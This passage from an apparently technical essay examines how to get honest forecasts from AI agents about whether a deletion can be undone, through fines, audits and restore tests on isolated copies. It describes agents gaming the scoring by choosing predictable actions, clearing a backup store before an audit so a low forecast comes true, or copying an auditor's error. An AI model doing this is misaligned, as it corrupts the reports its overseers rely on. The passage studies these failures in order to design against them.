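as long as the fine is large enough to give a single best forecast and the result lies between 0 and 1. With p = 0.3 and α = 0.2, the forecaster states 0.233 without a fine, 0.275 at m = 1 and 0.296 at m = 10.

Chan's remedy is to drop the score and pay a flat fee minus the fine. Honesty is then best for any positive m, because only the fine depends on the forecast. In the server example, this also removes the agent's incentive to prefer predictable actions, since honest forecasts of 0.6 for the untested store and 0 for permanent deletion both bring no fine.

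This method is difficult to use because somebody has to know p. Chan acknowledges this, and also says it is unclear how to fine an algorithm. In reinforcement learning, the developer can subtract the fine from the reward, so knowing p is the harder problem. For one deletion in fifty, an engineer might spend a morning checking the store's contents, error logs and passwords, then compare the result with the agent's forecast. This could teach the agent to make quick forecasts that match the engineer's slower checks. But if the engineer wrongly puts the chance at 0.8, the agent does best by stating 0.8 too.

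The audit has to examine the server as it was when the agent made its forecast. Otherwise, an agent that stated 0.1 for a store with a 0.6 chance of working could clear the store before the engineer arrived and cut its fine from 0.25m to 0.01m. Using the server's earlier state also keeps readers' reactions to the forecast from affecting the audit. But if the engineer relies on the agent's old log, the audit reintroduces that log's errors.

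### Testing the restore on a copy

The developer can also label the forecast by having someone else attempt the restore on a copy. The agent first fixes the exact command and then states its forecast. Software copies the folder, the backup store and their settings to an isolated machine and runs the command there. A tester who has not seen the forecast tries to restore the folder within 24 hours, using at most one hour of work. The label is 1 if the restored folder matches the original and 0 otherwise. The real deletion need not wait for the result, but the agent must run the same command that ran on the copy.

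An agent that never restores anything can no longer make its low forecasts come true. In the example with the cutoff, a competent tester would restore 90% of the folders whatever the forecast, so retraining would bring the forecast to 0.9 from any starting point. The developer can test just a sample of deletions, as long as the forecaster trains only on that sample. If copying and testing cost $400 per deletion tested, testing one deletion in twenty adds an average of $20 per deletion.

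Tests on copies also supply labels for actions that the agent refused. Nobody loses anything if a tester permanently deletes a copied folder, or deletes one on a copy of a server without backups. The developer therefore doesn't need random deletions on live servers to get these labels.

A single test doesn't remove the attraction of predictable actions, because an honest forecast still has an average penalty of p(1 − p). Two independent tests could remove it. If their labels are y₁ and y₂, the developer can use the penalty

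(q − y₁)(q − y₂)

which has an average of (q − p)² and so comes to zero for an honest forecast of any chance. This is an inference from the algebra, and it works only if the tests really are independent. Two attempts on copies of the same broken store will both fail, and the formula then gives the ordinary Brier penalty.

Several groups have run restoration tests for other purposes. In one experiment, Waghmare and Sufi had a test program, not an agent, restore four files in each of four situations using three methods, for 48 results. When a colleague had edited a different paragraph after the agent did, merging the changes recovered the original text and kept the colleague's work. When the edits overlapped, the program left the conflict unresolved.

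*EvoUndo* (2026) shows how much the definition of success matters. It tested whether a program could undo one change to an agent's software while keeping a later, valid change. Restoring a full snapshot failed in all 300 tasks because it erased the later change. Saving only the values that the first change touched succeeded in all 300 tasks when the changes affected different parts of the software, but in only 159 when they affected the same part.

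A test also needs a standard that accounts for natural variation. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) measured whether restoring a saved version of an agent brought back its behaviour. Two runs of the same agent had a match of 0.95, so a perfect match would have been the wrong standard. The restored agent behaved like the original under a test that allowed a difference of one task in twenty. When the old version was unavailable and a program had to write an undo from scratch, the match was about 0.16 lower.

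Scoring an agent's forecasts against such tests goes a step further, and the case for it here is inferred from how the labels arise. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep working over long periods, the benchmarks AppWorld and τ-bench check whether an action was correct but not whether a wrong one could be traced and undone. A test copy of a server may also lack the load and access restrictions of the real one, and nobody can test on a copy whether a customer will return a payment or forget an email.

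Separate rewards and tests on copies fit together well. If the agent fixes its command before forecasting, the command earns nothing for accuracy, and the label comes from an isolated test, then the forecast cannot change the outcome on which the developer scores it. The forecaster is in the same position as one who predicts the weather, apart from any influence through shared weights. The table shows what each method does alone:

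| Method | Choice of action | Later conduct | Readers' reactions | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rewards | Closed unless the action depends on the forecast | Closed unless conduct depends on the forecast | Open | Open |
| Hidden forecasts | Open if the forecaster also acts | Open if the forecaster also acts | Closed | Closed with a fixed rule for hidden cases |
| Competing forecasters | Closed if the rival knows as much | Closed if the forecasts agree | Closed for choices between actions and for weak reactions | Open |
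| Flat fee and audits | Closed if the auditor knows p | Closed if the audit uses the earlier state | Closed if the audit uses the earlier state | Closed if the auditor ignores the agent's log |
| Tests on copies | Open with one test | Closed | Closed | Closed |
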